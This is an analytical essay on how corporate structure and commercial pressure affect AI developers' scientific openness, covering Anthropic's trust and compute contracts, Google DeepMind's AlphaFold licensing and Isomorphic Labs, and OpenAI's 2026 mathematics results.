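The trustees themselves choose new trustees by majority vote, after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. Trustees serve one-year terms that they can renew indefinitely. The trust has five seats, one of which was empty when Anthropic filed the prospectus. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs it. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who helped discover that the universe's expansion is accelerating.

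Anthropic's trustees are separate from its board, and the company intends them to have no financial stake in it. This is an advantage over OpenAI, where most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board they oversee. But OpenAI's Foundation must approve a change of mission or a sale of the company, and two attorneys general can enforce its commitments, whereas Anthropic's trustees mostly answer to one another.

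The trustees also have little direct power over research. According to Popular AI, the prospectus gives them no authority over daily management or strategy. If they thought Anthropic should publish a discovery it was keeping secret, they could advise the company to do so. If it refused, they would have to replace directors and hope the new ones gave different instructions. Their choice of directors can still matter to science. Narasimhan, whom they appointed in April 2026, is chief executive of the drug company Novartis and knows how a laboratory finding becomes a medicine. He might also face a conflict of interest if Anthropic begins to develop its own drugs.

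### Who can overrule the trust

When Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, but it did not publish the thresholds. In October 2026, loops found nothing in the charter that let shareholders override the trust. The charter let Class T stock be converted into ordinary shares only with the trust's consent, so any power to override the trustees had to be in the trust agreement, which was still private.

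The listing gave insiders more of this power. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the October prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The employees' votes come through Class E stock. Before the listing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described the planned employee stock as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues.

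The trust is therefore well protected against outside investors but not against the people it is supposed to oversee. If the trust's directors halted a valuable product on safety grounds and the founders objected, the employees would decide the outcome, and many of them own stock that would lose value because of the halt. OpenAI's staff faced a similar choice in November 2023 and backed Sam Altman against the board. Anthropic's employees may care more about safety than OpenAI's did, since many joined for that reason, but nobody has yet tested this.

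The trust would be in a stronger position if most of the founders left. Mowshowitz expects that it would run Anthropic from then on, but he thinks it serves good corporate governance more than AI safety.

### Control that comes from contracts

Amazon and Google have no general votes, but Anthropic depends on them for compute. Anthropic orders capacity long before it expects to use it, often under contracts it cannot easily leave. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) describes the main agreements in the October prospectus.

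| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Google | At least about $114.5 billion through July 2033 | Anthropic pays whether or not it uses the capacity |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion through April 2036 | Anthropic pays whether or not it uses the capacity |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion through May 2033 | Anthropic pays whether or not it uses the capacity |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion into 2029 | From early 2027, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice |
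| Google and others, for Google-designed chips | An estimated $125 billion to $150 billion, for delivery in 2028 to 2031 | The amount depends on delivery, deployment and price |

Anthropic can end the Google, Amazon and Microsoft agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic's compute commitments came to $895.4 billion by November. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate of $17.0 billion. About $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 30, which Anthropic can easily pay, since Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion even before the listing. Most of the remaining money will have to come from new customers.

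These contracts change what it costs Anthropic to do science. Working on a protein or a conjecture costs almost nothing extra if it uses capacity that Anthropic has paid for and cannot sell, but when capacity is short, science uses hours that paying customers could have bought. Capacity was short in the third quarter of 2026, when Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term compute and went from an operating profit of $974 million in the previous quarter to a loss of $567 million. Compute took 58% of its revenue, as Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*.

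Several suppliers also finance the company under certain conditions. In March 2026 Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's stock and agreed to provide up to $20 billion more, partly conditional on Anthropic's revenue over the preceding twelve months meeting certain targets. Google may defer that money if revenue falls short. Amazon agreed to provide up to $15 billion in $5 billion installments, each available when Anthropic reaches a compute capacity milestone under their commercial agreements. AMD promised up to $5 billion as its chips reached delivery and deployment milestones. Google's revenue condition gives Anthropic a reason to avoid anything that would reduce sales, and none of the conditions gives it a reason to do research that brings in no revenue.

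The listing weakened this pressure somewhat. Google and AMD paid $12.5 billion of the promised money immediately by buying stock, which left $10 billion of Google's financing and $2.5 billion of AMD's subject to conditions. Both sums are small compared with the $117 billion that Anthropic kept.

Broadcom has the most complicated relationship with Anthropic. It leases computing equipment to Anthropic and has agreed to lend it up to $42 billion to pay the rent. The loan carries 9% interest, which is added to the debt rather than paid in cash. If Anthropic borrowed the full amount at once and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe about $65 billion, with interest compounded annually. Broadcom also bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock in November. Anthropic acknowledges in its filing that the loan creates potential conflicts of interest, according to a Reuters report cited in *Broadcom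 will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips* (Dina, 2026).

There is no public evidence that a supplier has used its contract to influence Anthropic, and Zinner rightly points out that having such rights doesn't show that anyone has used them. But a supplier would probably apply pressure in private, by delivering slowly or negotiating hard, so the lack of public evidence is only mildly reassuring.

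A supplier can gain influence over an AI developer, as Microsoft did at OpenAI. Microsoft's first $1 billion investment, in 2019, gave it privileged access to OpenAI's models and a chance to steer OpenAI's work, according to Common Wealth's *Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership in AI*. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, in the Harvard Law Review, attributes Altman's return to OpenAI in 2023 to Microsoft's role as both investor and supplier, and to a workforce that the company could not replace.

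Anthropic is less exposed than OpenAI was, because it buys from several competing suppliers and can raise money elsewhere. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, an Epoch AI case study of Anthropic, Hutcheson concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to the company's growth. However, its suppliers Google and SpaceXAI both build rival models. Anthropic expected its payments to SpaceXAI to reach about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity arrived, and from 2027 SpaceXAI will be able to withdraw that capacity on three months' notice. The suppliers' leverage is probably small while Anthropic's revenue keeps growing, and would increase quickly if growth stopped.

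### What Anthropic told investors about research and its mission

Mowshowitz describes the core of Anthropic's business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Work in biology or mathematics therefore competes for compute with work that Anthropic thinks its business depends on. Such scientific work is safest where it also improves the models or attracts customers. Anthropic intends to use the money from the listing for general corporate purposes, including compute and infrastructure, so it can spend as much or as little on science as it likes.

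The filing also addresses the conflict between mission and profit. Anthropic reminds investors of its duties as a public benefit corporation and states its purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Lichtenberg notes that it also warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz finds the treatment of these risks brief. He thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, because it wants to look like a normal company.

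A company selling shares has an obvious reason to do this, so the prospectus may be a poor guide to what the founders would give up. By Mowshowitz's account, it seems clear in the prospectus that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will not slow its development of frontier models unless the rest of the industry does too. Slowing alone might only give the lead to a less careful rival, but this policy also costs shareholders the least.

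### Whether legal form changes conduct

Lévesque tests structures like this one by comparing three companies with different legal forms. Google's parent, Alphabet, is an ordinary for-profit corporation. OpenAI went from a nonprofit to a capped-profit company to a public benefit corporation, and Anthropic combines a public benefit corporation with a trust. All three claim to work for humanity's benefit. Lévesque compares each company's mission and structure with its conduct, reasoning that the three should behave differently if legal form mattered much.

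Lévesque finds that all three behave alike, "resolving any tensions in favor of financial interest", because they need so much capital. Anthropic, for instance, had an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

Figures like these show that the companies are under pressure but not that they always yield to it, and their record is mixed. OpenAI's removal of its profit cap fits Lévesque's thesis. But OpenAI's legal form also made a difference, because the nonprofit kept control of the board after OpenAI's charitable status gave two attorneys general the power to insist on it. Anthropic's gift of 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund also fits the thesis poorly, since it reduced every other shareholder's stake. The gift is weaker evidence than giving up revenue would be, because it did not require Anthropic to run its business any differently.

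The comparison also doesn't show why the three companies converge. They compete for the same customers and researchers, so financial pressure may overwhelm their missions. Alternatively, their leaders may sincerely believe that a developer must stay at the frontier to do any good. None of the three appears to have replied publicly to Lévesque, but OpenAI has long argued that its mission requires more capital than donors would provide. If so, almost any profitable decision also serves the mission, which makes the argument very hard to test. Decisions that cost a company money and bring it no later advantage would be better evidence, but they are rare at all three. Lévesque has good grounds for saying that structure alone does not guarantee public benefit, but weaker grounds for saying that the companies resolve every tension in favor of profit.

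In *Coming Soon*, which announced the report, Lévesque (2026) predicts that the incentive to put mission above profit will shrink further as the companies go public. Shareholders usually provide the pressure for profit, but their influence is weak at Anthropic because they cannot outvote the founders. The pressure is more likely to come from employees who own stock and from the need to pay for compute.

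A listing also gives critics new tools, as Lévesque acknowledges, including shareholder activism and securities disclosure rules. Activists cannot win a contested vote at Anthropic. They can more easily sue over how its directors balance profit and mission, because together they would need only $2 million of stock, or about 24,000 shares at the offering price. Judges would be no less deferential to the directors, however. Disclosure may be more useful, since Anthropic must now publish accounts and major contracts that OpenAI, as a private company, can keep to itself. Outsiders know about Google's revenue targets and Broadcom's loan because Anthropic had to disclose them to sell its shares.

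## AlphaFold, from an open database to private drug design

Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and has no foundation or trust above it. Google bought DeepMind, then a small London laboratory, in 2014. Alphabet's directors have no stated public benefit to weigh. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold most of Alphabet's Class B shares, which carry ten votes each and have long given the pair just over half of all the votes.

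Google has probably given science more than any other AI developer. Its program AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and anyone can look up more than 200 million of its predictions for free. Google has been much less open with the later versions, which are more useful for designing drugs.

### What AlphaFold predicts

Proteins carry out most of the processes in a living cell. Each one is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Many drugs work by fitting into a pocket on a protein, so a chemist who knows the shape has a better idea of which molecules to try. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from the gene, but finding the shape by experiment often takes a year or more and typically involves growing the protein into a crystal and firing X-rays at it.

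AlphaFold 2, the version that made the program famous, predicts the position of each atom in a protein from the order of its amino acids. It first searches public databases for related proteins in other species. If two positions in the chain touch in the folded protein, a mutation at one often accompanies a compensating mutation at the other, so positions that change together across species are probably close together in the fold. A neural network combines this evidence with patterns it learned from known structures, and estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is.

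Since 1994, a regular contest called CASP has tested such programs on proteins whose structures laboratories have found but not yet published. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 nearly matched the accuracy of experiments. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, and John Jumper shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work.

### The public archive behind it

The known structures came from the Protein Data Bank (PDB), an archive that dates from 1971. Governments and charities funded the research behind virtually all of them. Journals generally require authors to deposit a new structure before publication, so the archive holds nearly every structure that academic laboratories have found. *Protein Data Bank (PDB)*, a history of the archive, counts more than 230,000 structures and describes programs like AlphaFold 2 as their most widely appreciated benefit.

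*Impact*, from the archive's American operator, RCSB PDB, estimates that replacing the archive's contents would cost more than $20 billion, assuming an average of $100,000 for each of more than 200,000 structures. A company that wanted only training data would need less, because it could skip many near-duplicates. But even a tenth of that sum, $2 billion, would have been a great deal to spend before anyone knew whether the method would work.

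Running the archive costs about 1% as much as determining the structures. Rutgers' *As the Protein Data Bank Thrives, Its Funding Is Renewed* reports one federal commitment of $49.4 million for core operations.

Anyone may use the PDB for any purpose, including commercial ones, because its managers have placed the contents in the public domain. DeepMind therefore needed no permission, paid nothing for the data and took on no obligation to share what it built.

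### AlphaFold 2 and its licenses

DeepMind published AlphaFold 2 in *Nature* in July 2021 and described the method in detail. It released the code under the Apache 2.0 license, which lets anyone use, change and sell it. It also opened a database of predicted structures with EMBL-EBI, a bioinformatics institute that European governments fund. EMBL-EBI's *License and Disclaimer* permits academic and commercial use of the predictions if users give credit. The database began with several hundred thousand structures and a year later had more than 200 million. EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* now offers more than 260 million.

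The weights were less open at first because their license barred commercial use. In *AlphaFold database is free, but running new prediction is for noncommercial use*, Meng (2021) told a user who seemed to work for a company that they could look up existing predictions for free. The company would apparently have to train its own weights to predict a new protein's structure.

DeepMind lifted that restriction in early 2022. Alvarez's copy of the code repository records the new license, which allows any use with credit, alongside a file of weights dated January 19. Alphabet already owned a drug-discovery company by then, Isomorphic Labs, which Hassabis had founded in 2021, so having a drug business did not by itself lead Alphabet to close the model.

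### AlphaFold 3 and the protest

The next version, AlphaFold 3, was worth more to a drug business because it predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules, which include most drugs. Google DeepMind developed it with Isomorphic, and *Nature* published the paper in May 2024 without the code or the weights.

Scientists could use AlphaFold 3 only through a website, the AlphaFold Server, and only for non-commercial work. At first each user could run ten predictions a day. Users had to choose small molecules from a short list, so a chemist could not submit a new drug candidate. According to EMBL-EBI's training course, users may not train machine-learning models on the server's results or put those results into docking or screening tools, which test how well large numbers of molecules fit a protein.

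Many scientists objected that they could not check the paper. GEN's *AlphaFold 3 Angst* describes researchers emailing each other within an hour of publication. One of them, the computational biologist Stephanie Wankowicz, recalled the complaint as "We can't test them. We can't reproduce them." Even one of the paper's peer reviewers, Roland Dunbrack of the Fox Chase Cancer Center, did not receive the code despite asking for it repeatedly during the review, according to Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024).

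Dunbrack and nine other scientists wrote to *Nature* on May 14. They thought the disclosure was suitable for a company website but fell below the scientific standard of being "usable, scalable, and transparent". Undark reported that more than 1,000 people had signed the letter by May 28. *Nature* required authors to make their code available, and the signatories wanted that rule to apply to everyone. Its editors replied that private companies pay for most of the world's research and development, that much of this work never appears in a journal, and that journals should work with companies to publish more of it.

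That reply has some merit, since rivals can still learn from a paper without code that a method works and roughly how. But a company also benefits from a journal's approval, which it can't get by posting the paper on its own site, and *Nature* gave that approval without requiring the usual disclosure.

*Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, appeared to suggest that biosecurity was a reason for withholding the code. ASBMB's *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source* points out that DeepMind had never explicitly given that reason. According to Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*, DeepMind said that a server balanced access for researchers against its commercial interests. The server's restrictions fit the commercial explanation better, because they stopped people from testing new drug candidates, which was Isomorphic's business, but let them model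 how a protein binds to DNA.

Soon after the letter, Pushmeet Kohli of Google DeepMind promised a downloadable version for academics within six months. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024) dates the release to November 11, just over six months after the paper.

Google still controls who gets the weights. Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3* request form limits them to non-commercial organizations, including universities, charities, news organizations and government bodies, and lets Google refuse anyone. Recipients may not pass the weights to other organizations. Each file contains a unique identifier tied to the person who requested it, so Google could probably trace a leaked copy. A university chemist may use the weights for the university's own research but not for a project on behalf of a drug company.

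The code's license later became less restrictive than the weights' license. The code's first license barred commercial use and required altered versions to carry the same terms. By June 2026, Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3* code page listed it under Apache 2.0. Companies may now build on the code, but it only runs a trained model, so they still have to obtain their own weights.

| Release | Code | Weights | Predictions |
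|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2, July 2021 | Any use (Apache 2.0) | Non-commercial use (CC BY-NC 4.0) | Any use of the database, with credit (CC BY 4.0) |
| AlphaFold 2, from January 2022 | Any use | Any use, with credit (CC BY 4.0) | Any use of the database, with credit |
| AlphaFold 3, May 2024 | Withheld | Withheld | Non-commercial use through the server; no docking, screening or training of models |
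| AlphaFold 3, November 2024 | Non-commercial use, same terms for altered versions (CC BY-NC-SA 4.0) | Non-commercial organizations, at Google's discretion | Non-commercial use; no training of similar models |
| AlphaFold 3, by June 2026 | Any use (Apache 2.0) | Non-commercial organizations, at Google's discretion | Non-commercial use; no training of similar models |

The ban on training is the hardest term to defend. Google trained AlphaFold 3 on structures that public laboratories had given away without conditions, yet it forbids those laboratories to train a similar model on AlphaFold 3's output. They can still train on the PDB and on AlphaFold 2's predictions, so the ban has delayed rivals more than stopped them. Google DeepMind released AlphaGenome 2, a DNA model, in November 2026 without weights and with a similar ban, according to Toolome's *AlphaGenome 2*.

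### Isomorphic Labs

Isomorphic Labs is a separate company from Google DeepMind, though Alphabet created it and Hassabis is its chief executive. VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind open-sources AlphaFold 3* describes the two as sister organizations. Isomorphic designs its own drugs and also works for established drug companies.

Alphabet is no longer Isomorphic's only funder. Isomorphic raised $600 million in March 2025, $2.1 billion in May 2026 and $5 billion in November 2026, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026). The company declined to disclose its valuation, so outsiders cannot work out how large a stake the new investors received. According to Isomorphic Labs (2026), Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital led the latest round and Alphabet again invested significantly. The UK Sovereign AI Fund, which invests government money,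 took part in both 2026 rounds, so British taxpayers will share in any profits, while taxpayers elsewhere who paid for structures in the PDB will not.

Isomorphic has agreements with Eli Lilly, Novartis and Johnson & Johnson that could be worth billions of pounds, but little of that was guaranteed. Dubach (2026) counts $82.5 million in upfront cash, about one-fiftieth of the headline value. Robinson (2026) reports in *MSD & Isomorphic Labs Partner on Oncology AI Drug Discovery* that the drug company MSD, known as Merck in the United States, agreed in November 2026 to combine its proprietary data with Isomorphic's system for cancer research.

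None of Isomorphic's drugs had reached a clinical trial by then. The company reported positive results from preclinical tests, which are done before any human takes the drug. Its own programs are in cancer and immune disease. According to Dubach, US regulators had not approved any AI-discovered drug as of February 2026.

### What Isomorphic disclosed about its system

On February 10, 2026, Isomorphic announced the Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine, or IsoDDE, in a 27-page technical report. Clinical Laboratory International lists four tasks that the report covers: predicting how a small molecule sits in a protein, predicting how tightly it binds, predicting how an antibody attaches to its target, and finding pockets on a protein where a drug might fit.

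In its announcement, Isomorphic claims that its system is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a hard test of unfamiliar proteins and molecules. It also claims that the system predicts binding strength better than physics-based simulations, which need far more computing power.

The report contains test scores but little about how the system works. In Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, Isomorphic's president, Max Jaderberg, calls the underlying models "profoundly different" from other efforts and attributes the progress to compute, data and algorithms, a list too general to explain what changed. The company does not plan to reveal more. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist at Columbia University who builds open versions of AlphaFold, considers IsoDDE a major advance but says that "we know nothing of the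 details".

IsoDDE's accuracy on molecules very different from those in its training data impressed AlQuraishi most. Outsiders are least able to check this claim, because a program can score well on a supposedly unfamiliar molecule if its developers trained it on a close relative, and nobody can rule that out without knowing what the training data contained. Isomorphic's partners can test IsoDDE on their own unpublished molecules, so MSD's decision to sign up nine months later is some evidence that it works. But partners don't have to publish what they find.

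Scientists also disagree about whether private data explains the improvement. Drug companies hold many structures that they never deposited in the PDB, and Isomorphic had made extensive efforts to get access to such data, according to Diego del Alamo, a structural biologist at Takeda Pharmaceuticals. Del Alamo could not tell how much the extra data had contributed. Gabriele Corso, who helped develop an open rival called Boltz-2, doubts that it was essential, because Corso's team was still making large gains with public data. If Corso is right, academics can catch up by finding better methods; otherwise, they would also need the drug companies' cooperation.

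### The open rebuilds

Outside groups have rebuilt each published version of AlphaFold, usually within about a year. They wanted models that companies could use and that anyone could retrain, since DeepMind had not released AlphaFold's training code.

| Model | Developer | Main support | First release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFold | AlQuraishi's laboratory at Columbia and partners | Research grants and a consortium of companies | June 2022, 11 months after AlphaFold 2 |
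| Chai-1 | Chai Discovery, a San Francisco startup | Investors including Thrive Capital and OpenAI | September 2024, 4 months after AlphaFold 3 |
| Boltz-1 | Researchers at MIT | US government grants and an MIT health center that a charity funds | November 2024, 6 months after AlphaFold 3 |
| OpenFold3 (preview) | The OpenFold consortium | Member companies and donated computing | October 2025, 17 months after AlphaFold 3 |

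The work took less time than the dates suggest, because each group began some time after the original paper. Boltz-1 took its developers about four months. The groups also had a detailed paper to follow, even when they had no code, so they benefited from years of Google's trial and error.

Drug companies pay for part of this open work out of self-interest. Woody Sherman, who chairs OpenFold's executive committee, founded the drug company Psivant Therapeutics, according to Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*. Such companies could not use AlphaFold 3's weights, and most would rather not depend on Isomorphic, a competitor. By sharing the cost of an open model, each gets a tool that none would have found worth building alone. Venture investors have backed both sides. Thrive Capital invested early in Chai and also led Isomorphic's first two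 funding rounds.

On familiar tests, the best rebuilds now come close to AlphaFold 3. A common benchmark, PoseBusters, measures how often a model places a small molecule within two ångströms of its true position, about the width of an atom. Chai-1 did this in 77% of cases and AlphaFold 3 in 76%. Scientific American reports that similar models have nearly matched AlphaFold 3 overall and can do some things it cannot. Boltz-2, which MIT scientists released in 2025, predicts binding strength as well as shape. The preview of OpenFold3 was still behind AlphaFold 3 on some kinds of molecule.

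The rebuilds are further behind IsoDDE, which predicts binding strength better than Boltz-2, according to Isomorphic's own figures. Newer open models keep appearing. Toolome's *OpenDDE* describes a drug-discovery model. Its developers released a preview in July 2026, five months after Isomorphic's report, and permit commercial use. Only Isomorphic and its partners can run IsoDDE, so there is no independent comparison of it with OpenDDE.

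Some of the newest work combines contributions from companies, universities and charities. Toolome's *Nucleo* reports that a Stanford laboratory and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large research charity, worked with the chipmaker NVIDIA on a model for RNA. They started from Protenix, an open rebuild of AlphaFold 3 by ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Google published AlphaFold 3's design in enough detail for ByteDance to copy it, so a Stanford biologist can build on the design without asking Google for anything. Researchers cannot do the same with IsoDDE, because its design has not been published in such detail.

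### What science gained

The largest figures on AlphaFold's use come from Google. *AlphaFold* (Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 3 million researchers in over 190 countries have used the database, including more than a million in low- and middle-income countries. It also reports more than 35,000 papers citing AlphaFold and 8 million predictions on the AlphaFold Server. These figures are strong evidence that scientists want the tool, but a person who looks up one protein counts the same as a laboratory that relies on the database every day.

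*AI in Science: Emerging evidence from AlphaFold 2* (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025) has the most detailed figures on AlphaFold's effects on research. The Innovation Growth Lab study covers 5 million papers, patents, clinical articles and protein structures. It compares researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 with others in structural biology, matched on their earlier records. AlphaFold's users submitted 45% to 49% more experimental structures but published only 2.5% more papers. The structures they submitted tended to be less like those already known. Papers linked to AlphaFold were twice as likely to be cited in clinical articles, though the researchers themselves saw no such increase.

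On many measures, other leading methods in structural biology had similar effects on the researchers who used them. AlphaFold's main advantage is that many more people use it. About 2 million researchers worked on papers linked to it directly or indirectly, but this is a loose measure because an indirect link can be a citation of a paper that cites AlphaFold. Innovation Growth Lab's *Impacts of AI in Science* acknowledges that Google DeepMind supported the study, and Hassabis and colleagues cite it as independent. The 2.5% figure is unimpressive, which suggests that the sponsor did not choose the findings.

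*How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) is more cautious, finding that across the field, laboratories determine structures by experiment at almost the same rate as before AlphaFold 2. Researchers seem to use the predictions to help with experiments rather than replace them.

Both studies can be right. About a fifth of the structures that laboratories deposited in 2024 came with papers citing AlphaFold 2. If AlphaFold raised the output of those laboratories by 45%, the total would be only about 7% higher than without it, which is easy to miss in a yearly count. The more productive laboratories may also have taken up AlphaFold first. Matching laboratories on past records reduces that problem but cannot remove it, because a laboratory that has just hired five people may have the same past record as one that has not.

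Hill and Stein's clearest result is that, after the release, basic research on proteins with no previously known structure grew by 15% to 40% relative to proteins that already had one. Private research would be unlikely to provide this benefit, because little-studied proteins seldom have an obvious market. Hill and Stein have found no sign yet that early drug development is moving toward the same proteins, but it may still do so, since drug projects take years to start.

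### Whether profit paid for the science

Academic groups had the same archive and a regular contest for more than two decades before DeepMind came close to experimental accuracy. DeepMind added computing power, a large team that worked on one problem for several years, and an owner that could wait for a return. Universities are poor at keeping such a team together because they reward individual papers and depend on students who leave. The public then received predictions for nearly every known protein without paying for their development, so on this view Google's advertising profits funded a public good that governments had failed to provide.

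In the terms used earlier, Google captured almost none of AlphaFold 2's value as income, so a was close to zero, but B was large. Giving the predictions away helped Google gain a Nobel Prize, publicity and a reputation that attracted scientists. AlphaFold 3 and IsoDDE have a higher a, because a drug company will pay to know which molecule binds to a target. Openness then costs Alphabet money, and the company has become less open as its models have become more useful for drugs. Concern about misuse could also have led to this change, but AlphaFold 3's terms mostly separate commercial users from non-commercial ones, and non-commercial users can be dangerous too.

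Defenders of Isomorphic can argue that medicines need private money, because clinical trials are expensive and usually fail, and investors would hardly have put up $7.7 billion for a company that gave its work away. This is a good argument for drug patents but a weaker one for keeping the model secret, because a patent protects a molecule regardless of which program designed it. A company could patent a drug it designed with Boltz-2, which anyone may download. Secrecy gives Isomorphic an advantage over other drug designers and a service to sell them. Investors may well have required that advantage, but a patient's interest is in getting a drug from whoever finds it first.

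### Whether public data became private property

The opposing case is that taxpayers and charities paid for the experiments recorded in the PDB, and a private company now sells designs that depend on them. Repeating those experiments would cost more than $20 billion. Most of those taxpayers have no share in Isomorphic, and they will pay again if its drugs reach the market. Isomorphic's November funding round alone raised about a hundred times the $49.4 million that the US government committed to running the PDB.

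Put this way, the complaint is too broad, because it would also apply to drug companies. They have used the PDB for decades, and its managers chose terms that allow this because they wanted the data to lead to medicines. Google's copying also doesn't stop anyone else from using the data. The archive still has everything it held in 2020, and laboratories are adding to it at nearly the same rate. The broader argument that AI companies enclose a commons fits better when a company's use of shared material limits what others can do with it.

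Keeping methods secret harms public science more than using the data does. When DeepMind explained AlphaFold 2, thousands of scientists learned how to build on it, and the explanation was arguably as valuable as the predictions. If Isomorphic has worked out how to make accurate predictions for unfamiliar molecules, it has solved what AlQuraishi calls "the really hard problem", and everyone else has to solve it again. Governments will pay for part of that duplicated work through grants like those behind Boltz-1.

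Secrecy also affects which diseases benefit. Isomorphic is working on cancer and immune disease, where successful drugs earn a great deal. The free database has a section on neglected tropical diseases, and a scientist in Nairobi can use it to find possible drug targets in a parasite. But to test molecules against those targets, the scientist would need predictions like IsoDDE's, and would have to get them from an open model that is probably less accurate.

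The PDB could require anyone who trains a model on its data to publish the weights. Such a rule would be hard to enforce, since copyright gives little protection to facts such as the positions of atoms and the existing data is already in the public domain. It might also drive away the drug companies that use the archive and now support open models. Funding agencies could more easily pay for open rebuilds and for new measurements that any developer can train on. This funding could keep open models within a year or two of private ones if what they lack is a method. Much more money would be needed if they lack data like MSD's, which the drug companies spent decades collecting and have no duty to share.

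## OpenAI's mathematics results: what was released and what was withheld

In 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of theorems but withheld the model that found them and most details of how it did so. Hardly anyone pays for theorems, whereas drug companies will pay to use Isomorphic Labs' drug-design system, which is why Isomorphic keeps it secret. Mathematicians can check many of the proofs without OpenAI's help, but they have to rely on OpenAI's account of nearly everything else.

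### From ten results to 722 manuscripts

In May 2026 OpenAI published a disproof, found by an unreleased model, of the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* lists five later papers that build on this work, one of which refutes another well-known conjecture for the real numbers. Researchers can evidently use a published argument even when the model that produced it is private.

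The ten advances, found by an internal version of OpenAI's next major model, followed at the start of August. They included new limits on how densely spheres can fit together in high dimensions. OpenAI's staff prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then translated each argument into Lean. OpenAI would not credit human authors with arguments the model had generated, but it took responsibility for the correctness of those arguments.

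OpenAI said finding the solutions cost roughly $2,000 in total, at the prices it charges for a public model. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, understood the figure as up to $2,000 for each problem, which would make the total up to ten times as high. He also noted that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had spent money on without solving them. Within a week, *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (Howlett, 2026) reported harsher criticism from others, who charged that the release broke the rules of research.

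On September 8 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven Millennium Prize Problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. The problem is to determine whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smooth must stay smooth forever or can break down, for instance because its speed becomes infinite at some point.

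OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof, both written out and in Lean, that a flow can break down in a finite time. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports that the run used 10,000 AI agents and took 88 hours. The computing cost millions of dollars, more than the prize money would have covered. In the terms used earlier, OpenAI's reward was almost entirely B, the benefits other than income from the result.

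OpenAI had begun training the model eleven days earlier, on August 28. By September 21, the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. OpenAI did not publish those proofs at the time. For two weeks, mathematicians working on open problems knew that OpenAI might already have the answers but could not find out.

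OpenAI posted the proofs on October 6 in 722 manuscripts on GitHub, a website for sharing code. They fall into 372 groups of related results. None solves another Millennium Prize Problem, but one comes closer to the Riemann hypothesis than any earlier result. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) reports that Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University thought this result would have earned a human "an instant Fields Medal".

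The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The relevant zeros all have a real part between 0 and 1, and Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that the real part is always 1/2. OpenAI's model proved that it is never above 7/8. Because the zeros are symmetric around 1/2, it is also never below 1/8, so the proof excludes a quarter of the possible range. Mathematicians had previously excluded only narrow regions at the edges, as Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) explain in *On mass-produced math*.

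This limits how much the number of primes below x can differ from the standard estimate. Ignoring smaller factors, the maximum error falls to about x^(7/8), and the full hypothesis would lower it to about x^(1/2). For x = 10^16, the limit is 10^14, and the full hypothesis would reduce it to 10^8, which is a million times smaller.

### How the advisory group came about

OpenAI approached several mathematicians about joining an external advisory board. They agreed with OpenAI to set up an independent group instead, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), and invited others to join. The Institute for Advanced Study, a private research center in Princeton, hosts the group, whose existence became public on September 21. Its nine members include the Fields medallists Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten, and none accepts payment for the work.

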